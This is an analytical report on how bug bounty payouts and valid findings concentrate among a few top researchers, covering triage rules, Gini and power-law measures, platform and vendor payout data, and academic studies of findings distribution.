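# How bug bounty findings and earnings concentrate among a few top researchers

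## How bug bounties pay, and how concentration is measured

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues) traces the idea to Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, which launched a program in 1995. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run programs, as do AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which started theirs in recent years. The participants are called researchers, or sometimes hackers, hunters or white hats. Some have jobs at other companies, some look for bugs full-time and some are academics, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

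A small group of bug bounty researchers reports a large share of the flaws and earns a large share of the money, while most people who try earn nothing. This inequality is hard to measure because the figure depends on which people and which results one counts. Both choices depend on how a report turns into a payment.

### The life of a report

Before researchers start looking for flaws, the organisation publishes a scope, which sets out what systems they may test, what kinds of flaw qualify and what methods are off limits. Google's program rules include the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read the home address a user has saved on a google.com service. Google's scope covers almost any of its web services that handle sensitive user data. It excludes sites that outside suppliers host under Google's brand, and Google normally pays nothing for flaws in a newly acquired company during the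 first six months.

Alongside its scope, a program publishes a reward table that sets payments by the kind of flaw and the importance of the system. In early 2025, Google offered $13,337 for the address leak. A flaw that let an attacker run code on the servers behind Google's most sensitive domains could earn $101,010, while the same kind of flaw in a minor company Google had acquired could earn $1,337 to $5,000.

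Bug bounty programs usually don't pay for time spent searching. A researcher may spend a month on a target, find nothing or only something out of scope, and earn nothing. One person told Akgul and colleagues of going days or even weeks without finding a flaw, and four of their 24 interviewees kept a full-time job elsewhere for a stable income. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) presents an economic model in which researchers of differing ability choose whether to put effort into searching. Google is an exception in that it also offers research grants that pay even when the researcher finds no flaw.

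Suppose the researcher finds the address leak. The report should describe the flaw, give steps to reproduce it and demonstrate the harm an attacker could do. It then goes to triage, the checking and sorting of incoming reports. At Google, security engineers do this work and pass real problems on to the product teams. Most reports lead to no product bug, as Wang and colleagues note, but a single report can lead to several. Reviewers also merge bugs that share an underlying cause. The number of reports therefore differs from the number of flaws.

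Triage ends in a verdict. The labels vary, but those in HackerOne's *Report States*, a help page of one of the two largest bounty platforms, are typical:

- *Resolved*: the flaw was real and the organisation has fixed it. The researcher gains seven points on the platform's reputation score.
- *Informative*: the information is correct but calls for no action, often because the organisation accepts the risk. The score stays the same.
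- *Duplicate*: someone reported the flaw earlier, or the organisation already knew of it.
- *Not applicable*: the report shows no reproducible security problem. The researcher loses five points.
- *Spam*: the report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or incomprehensible. The researcher loses ten.

Reviewers use judgement in reaching these verdicts. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for pairs of similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts, and found that researchers with higher reputations tended to fare better in borderline cases. Some of the measured gap between researchers may therefore come from how reviewers treat their reports rather than from what they find.

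Payment is the last step, and on HackerOne it usually comes after the flaw is confirmed and fixed, though HackerOne's *Post Submission Guide* lets each program decide when to pay. At Google, a panel sets the final amount. It multiplies the listed reward by 1.5 for a report that explains the root cause and proposes a fix, and halves it for a poor report, so the address leak could earn from about $6,700 to about $20,000. The panel can also reduce the amount for other reasons, for instance if the attack needs a lot of help from the victim.

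### Only the first report earns money

Almost all programs pay for the first valid report of a flaw and normally pay nothing for later ones, a rule Google describes as "First in, best dressed." A second researcher who found the address leak independently, after the same amount of work, would get no money. The rule also covers flaws that the organisation's own staff had already found, and on HackerOne a program may close several reports as duplicates when one fix resolves them all.

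A researcher often cannot check whether a report marked as a duplicate really is one. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, the program decides whether the later researcher may see the original report. Four of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that getting access to the original reassured them that the program was not lying.

Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, call this a tournament structure, and they split a researcher's success into parts:

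paid reports = reports submitted × share that are valid × share of valid reports that are paid

Someone who submits 20 reports, ten of them valid, and is first to report four of those ten flaws gets paid four times. The share of valid reports that are first falls as more people search the same target. Zrahia and colleagues had the full submission records of Bugcrowd, the other large platform, from 2012 to mid-2021, and found that in programs that offered money, only 18.5% of submissions received any. They count a duplicate as valid because the flaw is real, and call only the first report of it "unique". Other researchers count only the first report as valid, so "valid reports" may mean different things in different studies.

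### Where the records come from

A vendor program is run by a company for its own products, as Google does. A bounty platform hosts programs for many organisations and gives researchers one place to find them, file reports and collect payment. It may also triage reports and mediate disputes. A vendor has complete records of its own program but none of what the same researchers earned elsewhere. Platform records cover a researcher's work across hundreds of organisations, but they leave out vendors that run their own programs.

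Anyone can report to a public program, while a private program accepts reports only from researchers invited by the organisation or platform. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every program there starts as private and its reports stay confidential. The company warns organisations that going public can multiply the number of reports by five to ten. HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations* says that a researcher's chance of being invited depends on scores for past work, so invitations favour people with a track record.

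Confidentiality makes concentration hard to measure. Of the Bugcrowd programs that never changed status, 92% were private, and private programs accounted for nearly 80% of the money, so a study that relies on public pages misses most of it.

### Top share and the Gini coefficient

An example with ten invented researchers shows how the measures work. All ten report to programs that pay $20,000 for a critical flaw, $4,000 for a high-severity one, $1,000 for a moderate one and $400 for a low one. The severity points follow Zrahia and colleagues' scale, which gives five points for a critical flaw, four for high, three for moderate and two for low.

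| Researcher | Paid reports | Severity points | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 critical | 10 | $40,000 |
| Ben | 5 high | 20 | $20,000 |
| Chen | 30 low | 60 | $12,000 |
| Dora | 2 high | 8 | $8,000 |
| Emil | 15 low | 30 | $6,000 |
| Farah | 5 moderate | 15 | $5,000 |
| Goran | 10 low | 20 | $4,000 |
| Hana | 3 moderate | 9 | $3,000 |
| Ivo | 1 moderate | 3 | $1,000 |
| Jun | 1 moderate | 3 | $1,000 |
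| **Total** | **74** | **178** | **$100,000** |

The top share is the fraction of the total that goes to a chosen top group. Ana is the top 10% of this group and has 40% of the money. Ana and Ben, the top 20%, have 60%. The measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining 40% is divided among the other eight.

The Gini coefficient reflects everyone's earnings. It ranges from 0, where everyone earns the same, to 1, where one person earns everything. It equals the average difference in earnings between two people drawn at random (allowing the same person twice), divided by twice the mean. For the ten, the average difference is $10,840 and the mean is $10,000, so the Gini coefficient is 10,840 / 20,000, or 0.54.

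### The power law

Real bounty data cover thousands of people, and analysts often summarise them with a curve. Under a power law, the fraction of people with more than x findings (or dollars) is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−g)

where m is the smallest amount in the data and g is the exponent. If g is 2, doubling x cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. If g is 1.2, doubling x leaves 44% of them, so very large values are much more common. A smaller g means more concentration.

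The top share follows in two steps. The richest fraction p of people are those above some threshold x, so p = (x/m)^(−g), which gives x/m = p^(−1/g). Adding up what everyone above x holds, and dividing by the total, gives a share of (x/m)^(1−g). Putting the first result into the second, the top fraction p holds

share = p^(1−1/g)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula in a different notation. Its exponent, α, describes the density of the distribution and equals g + 1. Both conventions are common, and mistaking α for g makes an extreme concentration look mild.

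The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve of top shares and the diagonal that equal incomes would produce. The area under the curve p^(1−1/g) from 0 to 1 is g/(2g−1). Subtracting the ½ under the diagonal and doubling the result gives a Gini coefficient of 1/(2g−1).

The 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the total, is one case of this. Setting 0.2^(1−1/g) equal to 0.8 gives g = ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) gives the corresponding Gini coefficient as about 0.7565.

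| g | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 0.83 |

Both formulas need g to be above 1. If g is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the share of any top group, however small, rises towards 100% as the number of people grows. In that case, a finite dataset still has a top share, but that share depends heavily on the one or two largest values.

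The curve is also an idealisation, so an exponent is a good summary only where somebody has checked the fit. Few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and many skewed ones, such as the log-normal, do not follow one at all. Fitting g to the 60% that Ana and Ben hold gives about 1.46, which implies that Ana alone should have 48% of the money, but Ana has 40%.

Small samples also tend to make the Gini coefficient too low, because they usually miss the rare extreme values. In *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables*, Taleb (2015) ran simulations with g at 1.1, where the true Gini coefficient is 0.83. The coefficient computed directly from the data averaged 0.71 for 1,000 people and 0.79 for a million. A vendor program with a few hundred researchers can therefore look more equal than a platform with 30,000, even if both follow the same distribution.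 Taleb recommends estimating the exponent first and calculating the Gini coefficient from it.

### Who belongs in the denominator

What "the top 10%" means depends on which researchers are counted. Suppose the ten researchers in the example are the only ones paid on a small platform. Ten more submitted valid reports but earned nothing, because their reports were duplicates or went to programs that do not pay. Another 30 submitted only invalid reports, and 150 opened an account but never submitted anything.

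| People counted | Number | Top 10% | Their share of the money | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at least once | 10 | 1 | 40% | 0.54 |
| At least one valid report | 20 | 2 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Submitted anything | 50 | 5 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Registered | 200 | 20 | 100% | 0.98 |

Earnings are the same in every row, and the gaps between the rows are just as large on real platforms. In August 2019 HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) reported more than 450,000 registered researchers and about 120,000 valid flaws since the platform began. Even if each flaw had been found by a different researcher, nearly three quarters of the accounts would have found none. On Bugcrowd, 31,754 people had submitted something by mid-2021, and 17.5% of them had been paid. The platform's 100 best-paid researchers are thus 0.3% of those who submitted, or 1.8% of those who were paid.

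The number of registered accounts is a poor denominator because it mostly reflects how easy it is to sign up. Everyone who submitted a report is the right group for estimating a newcomer's chances. Counting only people with a valid report is better for measuring how work is divided among those who find flaws. Fitting a power law requires a similar restriction anyway, because the distribution can't include zeros. In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar (2017) counted only people whom programs had publicly credited with a rewarded report, so their results look more equal than they would if they had counted everyone who tried.

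Hata and colleagues also had to work out which names and accounts belonged to the same person. They merged more than 6,400 names and accounts from 82 programs by hand, which left 2,504 people. Without that step, a prolific researcher who used five names would have looked like five moderately productive ones.

### Counts, severity and money

In this example, reports and earnings are almost equally concentrated, with Gini coefficients of 0.55 and 0.54, but different researchers lead. Chen filed the most reports, 41% of the total, while Ana earned the most money, 40% of the total, despite filing under 3% of the reports.

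Chen also ranks first by severity points. A critical flaw earns two and a half times as many points as a low one, but the programs in the example pay fifty times as much for it. Zrahia and colleagues acknowledge that the points rank flaws by severity but do not measure how much more severe one is than another.

A study by Munaiah and Meneely of 703 flaws in 24 products, cited by Hata and colleagues, found only a weak correlation between standard severity scores and the bounties paid. One reason may be that payment also depends, as it does under Google's rules, on which system has the flaw and how well the researcher wrote it up. Google ranks researchers on its Honorable Mentions list by the volume, validity and severity of their reports, not by their earnings. The choice of measure matters a great deal on Bugcrowd, where the 100 best-paid researchers earned 44% of the money with 14% of the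 submissions.

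## How payouts are divided among researchers

In the tenth edition of its annual report, HackerOne (2026) counts $89.1 million in bounties and 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026, both roughly a tenth higher than a year earlier. Its summary of that edition gives no breakdown by researcher. The latest breakdown is in the ninth edition, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (HackerOne, 2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025.

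### HackerOne's top 100

Programs on HackerOne paid out $81 million in that year. The ten highest earners received $7.6 million, or 9% of the total, and the top 100 received $31.8 million, or 39%. Subtracting the smaller groups from the larger ones gives this division:

| Group | Earnings | Share of total | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top earner | $1,079,738 | 1.3% | $1,079,738 |
| Ranks 2 to 10 | $6.5 million | 8% | $724,000 |
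| Ranks 11 to 100 | $24.2 million | 30% | $269,000 |
| Everyone else | $49.2 million | 61% | about $25,000 |

The last average is an estimate, because HackerOne does not state how many people earned a bounty. It gives a mean of $39,500 and a median of $13,800. If the mean covers everyone who earned something that year, there were about 2,050 earners ($81 million divided by $39,500), and the top 100 would be about 5% of them.

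The 1,025 researchers in the bottom half each earned no more than the median of $13,800, so together they earned at most $14.1 million, or 17% of the money. Combined with the top earners' shares, this limit implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.48. The true value must be higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone within a group earned the same amount.

The highest earners received a smaller share of the money than a power law would predict. The top 5% of researchers earned 39% of the money, which gives an exponent g of about 1.45 in the formula share = p^(1−1/g), where p is the fraction of researchers. With that exponent, the top ten would have earned about 19% of the money and the top earner about 9%, but the actual shares were 9% and 1.3%.

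A comparison within the top 100 gives the same result without relying on the estimate of 2,050 people. The top ten earned 24% of the top 100's total. Setting 0.1^(1−1/g) equal to 0.24 gives an exponent g of about 2.6, which implies a far more equal split than an exponent of 1.45. Much of HackerOne's money therefore goes to about a hundred well-paid professionals, and no one person receives more than a small share.

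Fewer researchers used to earn more than $100,000 a year. In 2019 HackerOne counted just over 50 who had done so in the past year. *The 2020 Hacker Report* (HackerOne, 2020) put the number at 146.

### What the HackerOne figures leave open

HackerOne describes the $31.8 million as the earnings of its top 100 "all-time earners". If this were a lifetime total, dividing it by one year's payouts would not show their share of that year's payouts.

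The $7.6 million for the top ten cannot be a lifetime total. By the time of the 2020 report, seven researchers had each passed $1 million in lifetime earnings and 13 more had passed $500,000, so the ten most successful had already earned at least $8.5 million between them. The same check is not conclusive for the top 100, but HackerOne lists their amount beside the top ten's among its figures for the year, which suggests that it is also an annual total.

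HackerOne may instead have picked the 100 people with the highest lifetime earnings and added up what they made that year. In that case, the share earned by the year's actual top 100 was at least 39%, since they must have made at least as much as any other 100 people.

The number of earners is less certain, and 2,050 looks too low. HackerOne's survey for the same edition had 1,825 respondents, all of whom had submitted at least one valid report since June 2024. Some may have earned nothing, because not every valid report earns a bounty, but a survey would still rarely reach so much of the population. With 84,900 valid reports in the year, 2,050 people would also have needed to file an average of 41 each.

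The mean and median may therefore leave out people who earned very little. If 5,000 people earned a bounty, for example, the mean would fall to $16,200, and the top 100 would be 2% of earners with the same 39% of the money. The 5% estimate is thus more likely to understate the concentration than to exaggerate it.

Annual earnings are also a poor measure of hourly pay, because researchers' hours vary widely. In HackerOne's survey, 31% of researchers spent one to nine hours a week looking for flaws, while 29% spent 30 hours or more. Some of the earnings gap between the median and top researchers reflects differences in hours worked.

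The division of payouts may have changed since mid-2025. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague said that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier, and that growth sped up in the third quarter. Payouts for the year to June 2026 rose by only 10%, so nearly all of that year's growth must have come between January and June. Sprague also expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. That could shift income towards the top researchers, but the payout totals do not show whether it has.

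### A few programs supply most of the money

HackerOne's payouts are even more concentrated among programs than among researchers. The ten largest programs paid $21.6 million, or 27% of the total, while the ten highest-earning researchers received 9%. The 100 largest programs paid $51.4 million, or 63%.

HackerOne hosts more than 1,950 programs, so the top 100 are about 5% of them. The top ten paid an average of $2.2 million each, the next 90 about $331,000, and the remaining 1,850 or so $16,000. That last figure is about what a researcher slightly above the median earned.

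The gap between the top 5% of programs (63%) and the top 5% of researchers (39%) probably overstates how much more concentrated payouts are among programs. The program count seems to include programs that accept reports without paying for them, and the researcher count seems to leave out low earners. Comparing the top ten programs with the top ten researchers avoids both problems, and payouts are still far more concentrated among programs.

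A researcher's income therefore depends heavily on having access to the programs that pay the most and doing well in them, not just taking part. The business software company Salesforce, which has a program on HackerOne, paid over $6.2 million in 2025. That is equal to more than a quarter of what HackerOne's ten largest programs paid in the year to June 2025. Salesforce's 696 participants sent in over 4,000 reports and earned an average of about $8,900 each.

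High advertised rewards don't necessarily mean high total payouts. In HackerOne's table of rewards by industry, the median for a critical flaw is $60,000 at cryptocurrency and blockchain companies and $3,000 at computer software companies. Yet the software companies paid out $9.7 million in the year, while the cryptocurrency and blockchain companies paid out $950,000.

HackerOne labels the amounts in that table as payouts, but they must be offers. Five percent of the cryptocurrency figures for critical flaws are $2 million or more, and $2 million is more than twice what the whole industry paid. A program's spending depends on how many valid reports it accepts as well as on how much it offers for each.

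### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Bugcrowd

Vendors that run their own programs publish how much they paid in total and, in most years, how many researchers they paid. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. In 2024, it paid $12 million to 660 researchers, according to the news site Fixed Intel.

Microsoft's bounty year runs from July to June. In the latest one, it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers the year before.

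Meta, a much smaller payer, gave over $2.3 million to close to 200 researchers in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out Over $2.3 Million in Bug Bounties in 2024* (2025).

| Program | Period | Total paid | Researchers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | $12 million | 660 | $18,000 |
| Google | 2025 | over $17 million | over 700 | $24,000 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,000 |
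| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | over $20 million | 562 | $36,000 |
| Meta | 2024 | over $2.3 million | close to 200 | $12,000 |

The means in the table are approximate, and they cannot show how unequal the payments are. Microsoft's mean fell by more than a quarter because the number of researchers rose by 63% while total payouts rose by about 18%. The top researchers may have earned less, or they may have earned more than ever while many newcomers received small awards.

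One change to Microsoft's rules is consistent with small awards. The company began paying for serious flaws in areas its programs had not covered, such as third-party components. ITPro reports that this brought in more than 300 extra reports and cost more than $800,000, or roughly $2,700 per report. That is well below what the average Microsoft researcher earned in a year, but the rule change explains only part of the growth in spending.

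Google's payouts are also split by product. According to Fixed Intel, Google's Chrome program paid $3.7 million to over 100 people in 2025, and its Cloud program paid $3.6 million to 143. Google paid another $2.9 million for flaws in Android and its own devices, and these three areas account for about 60% of its payouts. Someone who specialises in one of them competes with at most a few hundred successful researchers.

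One researcher's record suggests how unevenly Meta's paid reports are distributed. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) celebrates Philippe Harewood, who had over 500 paid reports in ten years, or about 50 a year. In 2024 Meta paid for about 600 reports, an average of three per paid researcher. If Harewood kept up the same pace that year, he had roughly 8% of the paid reports, though he was one of about 200 paid researchers. His share of the money is uncertain because his reports may have earned more or less than the average.

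Meta's spending has since grown. Meta (2025) reported paying over $4 million in bounties for 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025) counted 800 rewarded reports out of roughly 13,000. That is an average of about $5,000 per rewarded report, up from about $3,800 in 2024. Because these figures are per report, they do not show whether more people shared the money.

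Bugcrowd releases much less about its payouts. eWeek's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* gives a total of $1.53 million for the year to March 2016, more than four times the previous year's total. Bugcrowd's later *Priority One Report* described payouts as growing 15% to 20% a quarter, which compounds to 75% to 107% a year. Its latest annual report, which Bugcrowd (2026) announced in January, draws on surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 people.

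Google, Microsoft, Meta and Bugcrowd do not publish how their payouts are divided among researchers. The best evidence for Bugcrowd comes from academics it gave its records to. They found that the 100 best-paid researchers received 44% of payouts. This is close to HackerOne's 39%, although the Bugcrowd figure covers nine years of earnings and HackerOne's covers one.

The companies' figures can't be added together to measure concentration across the whole market, because the same person can earn money from HackerOne, Google and Microsoft in one year, and each company would count that person separately. Income across the market is more concentrated than it appears from the separate totals if the top earners are largely the same people everywhere, but may be less concentrated if they specialise.

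### Why platforms publicise their top earners

HackerOne publishes more about its top earners than about how payouts are distributed. When it announced the ninth edition, HackerOne (2025) put the $81 million under the heading "Researchers break new earning records" and left out the median. In the 2020 report, it celebrated its new millionaires and said hacking had become a viable career. CyberMaterial (2023) links to a public message congratulating one researcher on reaching $4 million.

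Such publicity is a cheap way to recruit people. Platforms sell customers the attention of many researchers, and newcomers who overestimate their chance of success add to that attention by spending unpaid hours searching for bugs. HackerOne's top earner made 78 times the median, so anyone who judges the work by its millionaires will greatly overestimate the typical income.

Another, more favourable explanation is that the earnings of the top 100 are useful information for an experienced security engineer with a good salary, who has little reason to care what the median researcher makes. A platform that never mentioned those earnings would struggle to attract the people who find the most valuable flaws. Customers may also be reassured that researchers of this calibre work on the platform.

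The timing is consistent with a recruitment effect but doesn't prove one. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) describes a community that had doubled in two years to more than a million registered accounts, and 63% more people submitted reports in 2020 than the year before. Those years followed the first wave of publicity about millionaire researchers, but they also included the Covid-19 pandemic and a rapid rise in the money on offer. Researchers earned $40 million on HackerOne in 2020, which helped take its all-time total past $100 million. The extra participants also create work for the platform and its customers, because someone has to check their invalid and duplicate reports.

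Since July 2026, Microsoft has ranked researchers on its annual top 100 list by total bounty earnings instead of points. In *From points to payouts* (2026), Microsoft argues that award amounts are a clearer sign of a researcher's impact now that bounties cover more of its products. It keeps a separate list for people with valid reports, whether or not they earned a bounty.

Microsoft also uses the rankings when deciding whom to invite to events such as Zero Day Quest, its live hacking contest, where researchers collected $2.3 million this year. A high rank can therefore lead to more chances to earn.

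## How valid findings are divided among researchers

Payouts don't reliably measure how many flaws each researcher finds, so earnings could be concentrated among a few people even if the findings are spread across thousands.

The most active researchers find far more than an equal share of flaws, but in most bounty data the top 5% find less than half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* made a stronger claim, that an elite few find the most flaws and the best ones. Its source was *Fixing a Hole*, a chapter by Ryan Ellis and four colleagues in the book *New Solutions for Cybersecurity*, but the counts in that chapter and in several other datasets support only the weaker claim.

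### Paid reports

In a study that Facebook funded, Ellis and colleagues counted the reports that earned a bounty in 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and in Facebook's own program over 45 months. The 7% of participants with ten or more paid reports earned 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%, according to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*, a critical review of the study.

The top 1% consisted of six people on HackerOne, who received 161 bounties (an average of 27 each), and seven at Facebook, who received 274 (an average of 39 each). Together they had about 10% of all bounties. If these 13 people were 1% of participants, there were about 1,300 participants in all. By that estimate, the most active 7% averaged about 18 bounties each, and everyone else averaged about two.

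A power law fitted to the 7% figure has an exponent g of about 1.55. It would give the top 1% about 20% of the bounties, twice their actual share. In HackerOne's recent payouts, the few people at the very top also received less than a power law predicts.

Trail of Bits estimates that the top seven researchers in Facebook's program earned an average of $34,255 a year, while the top six on HackerOne earned $16,544. The Facebook group found fewer flaws per month (0.87 against 1.17) but earned about $3,300 per flaw, compared with $1,200 for the HackerOne group.

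These averages spread each person's earnings over the full 45 or 23 months, even if that person was active for only part of the time. Someone who found 39 flaws at Facebook in one year and then stopped would have made about $128,000 that year. One Facebook participant earned $183,000 in 21 months. Trail of Bits, which sells security audits, uses the low averages to argue that companies should hire consultants instead of running bounties.

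Hata and colleagues studied more programs, 33 of them on companies' own websites and 49 on Bugcrowd or HackerOne. By August 2015, about 60% of the 2,504 researchers had earned only one bounty, and 67% had contributed to only one program. The top 20% of researchers had earned 64% of the bounties.

That 64% may be too low. Some programs listed names for each year or for the whole period without saying how many flaws each person had found. For those programs, Hata and colleagues counted one contribution each time a name appeared, so a researcher who reported 30 flaws in a year would have counted the same as someone who reported one.

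Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, measured the shape of the distribution instead of a top share. They collected rewards from 35 public HackerOne programs between December 2013 and February 2016, and counted how many bounties each researcher had earned in each program. The upper part of the distribution follows a power law with an exponent of 1.63, give or take 0.07. This exponent follows the same convention as g, so the top shares are:

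top 1%: 0.01^(1−1/1.63) = 17%

top 20%: 0.2^(1−1/1.63) = 54%

With the margin of error, the first figure is 15% to 19% and the second is 52% to 56%. Both assume that the power law holds for people with only one or two bounties and has no upper limit.

Maillart and colleagues found an upper limit, but they give it as about 40 bounties in the text and about 400 in a figure caption. Cutting the curve off at 400 lowers the top 1%'s share from 17% to 15%, while cutting it off at 40 lowers it to 9%. The top 20%'s share changes less, to 53% with the cutoff at 400 and 49% with the cutoff at 40.

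The limit of 40 fits the counts in *Fixing a Hole* better. Its six most productive HackerOne researchers averaged 27 bounties in total, and top researchers there typically reported to nearly five programs, so it would have been extraordinary for one person to earn 400 bounties in a single program.

### Findings on platforms and projects that pay little or nothing

Wooyun was the leading Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites. Researchers could report a flaw in almost any site, even if its owner had not agreed to take part, and they mostly earned prestige instead of money. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) analysed three and a half years of Wooyun's records, which contained 16,446 reports by 3,254 researchers.

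*Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) describes a study that divided researchers into two groups, each of which made about half of the reports. The productive group had 191 members, or 6% of the total, who averaged 43 reports each. The other 3,063 averaged about three. The top contributors made only 2% to 4% of the reports.

Zhao told Peters that a preliminary look at HackerOne's public data had shown patterns very similar to Wooyun's. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) later compared the two platforms. HackerOne had 99 organisations with public programs at the time, while Wooyun's reports affected about 70 times as many, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. If such different platforms divide findings in much the same way, bounties are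 unlikely to be the main cause of the concentration.

Findings on Open Bug Bounty, another platform that doesn't pay for reports, were far more concentrated. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) covers 158,794 reports that 703 people made between 2015 and October 2017. One person made over 23,000 of them, or more than 14%. The average was 226 reports per person, but the median was only ten, and 19% of the researchers made just one. The less productive half therefore made at most about 3,500 reports, or 2% of the total.

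Almost all of these reports concern cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browsers of a website's visitors. Software can scan large numbers of sites for it automatically, and the concentration of these reports largely reflects which researchers had a good scanner. The top researcher averaged more than 20 reports a day for nearly three years, and Ruohonen and Allodi conclude that people can't have found so many flaws by inspecting websites manually.

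The data on open-source software cover a much longer period. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021), in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, identified who had reported 4,756 publicly catalogued flaws in four projects, from around 2000 to January 2021. They found 2,193 reporters, of whom 2,060 were individuals and the rest organisations or teams. Overall, about 20% of the reporters made about 80% of the reports, but none of the four projects is quite that concentrated on its own:

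| Project | Individual reporters | Flaws with a known reporter | Division of reports | Flaws found by the project's own organisation | Flaws that earned a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (including Firefox) | 917 | 2,085 | 22% made 78% | 33% | 27–55% |
| Linux kernel | 790 | 1,955 | 28% made 72% | under 10% | 0–2% |
| PHP | 277 | 520 | 30% made 70% | under 10% | 22–33% |
| Apache web server | 160 | 196 | 41% made 59% | under 10% | 6% |

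The lower bounty figures count only confirmed payments. The higher ones include every flaw from anyone who ever received a bounty.

Bounties played almost no part in finding flaws in the Linux kernel, yet kernel flaw reports are slightly more concentrated than PHP's. Competition for bounties may add to concentration, but a project's reports can be highly concentrated without it.

### The results side by side

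The studies report different top shares, so the last column converts them to the share of the top 20%. A "~" marks an estimate.

| Source | Data | Period | People | Findings | Published result | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | 61 HackerOne programs; Facebook | 23 months; 45 months | about 1,300 | 4,145 | top 7% had 39% | ~57% |
| Maillart and colleagues | 35 HackerOne programs | December 2013 to February 2016 | counted separately in each program | — | exponent of 1.63 | ~54% |
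| Hata and colleagues | 82 bounty programs | to August 2015 | 2,504 | — | top 20% had 64% | 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wooyun | 3.5 years, to 2014 at the latest | 3,254 | 16,446 | top 6% had half | ~67% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | four open-source projects | about 2000 to January 2021 | 2,193 | 4,756 | top 20% had about 80% | about 80% |
| Ruohonen and Allodi | Open Bug Bounty | 2015 to October 2017 | 703 | 158,794 | top person had over 14% | ~95% |

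The estimates for Ellis, Maillart and Zhao come from the power-law formula. The 95% estimate for Open Bug Bounty comes from a log-normal curve with the same median and mean as the real data, because Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution fits that data slightly better than a power law. The 95% is probably too high, because the same curve would give the top person nearly a third of all reports, while their actual share was 14%.

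### Why the figures differ

Part of the variation comes from differences in the average number of findings per researcher. Everyone in these datasets has at least one finding, so if the average is a, the bottom 80% must have at least 0.8/a of the total. With an average of 1.5 findings, the top 20% can't have more than 47%. With Wooyun's average of five, they can have up to 84%, and with Open Bug Bounty's 226, almost all. Apache has only about 1.2 flaws per individual reporter, which by itself rules out a high concentration.

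Counting reports over a longer period usually raises the average for persistent researchers, while someone who reports one flaw and leaves stays at one. In the open-source projects, reporters averaged between one and four reports in a single year, and about half of each year's reporters on Linux and Mozilla were new. Mozilla's ten most productive reporters were active for a median of more than eight years, compared with about three for Linux's. This longer activity may help explain why Mozilla's reports are the most concentrated of the four.

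The results also depend on how a study counts people who work in more than one program. Maillart and colleagues count a researcher separately in each program, so someone with 20 bounties in each of five programs appears as five people with 20 bounties each instead of one person with 100. Hata and colleagues add up each person's bounties across programs, which may be why they get 64% instead of 54%. Ellis and colleagues could follow usernames from one HackerOne program to another but not to Facebook, so they count anyone active on both as two people.

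The overall figure for the four open-source projects is higher mainly because it groups Apache's many one-time reporters with Mozilla's most prolific ones. Adding up each person's work across projects changes little, because only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters found flaws in more than one.

Counting one researcher's different names as separate people also makes the data look more equal than they are. Alexopoulos and colleagues merged reporters who shared an email address or Twitter account, as well as names that were at least 90% similar, and then corrected others by hand. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a public list from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lacks such cleaning. In August 2026 it had 27,661 entries, including one that combined two named people with "others at Akamai".

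A team that shares an account has the opposite effect, because several people's work looks like one person's. Hata and colleagues removed teams they could recognise by name, while Alexopoulos and colleagues kept them. The only reporter to find flaws in all four open-source projects was iDefense, a bounty program that probably passed on the work of many people. Trail of Bits suspects that some of the top accounts in Ellis and colleagues' data also belong to teams.

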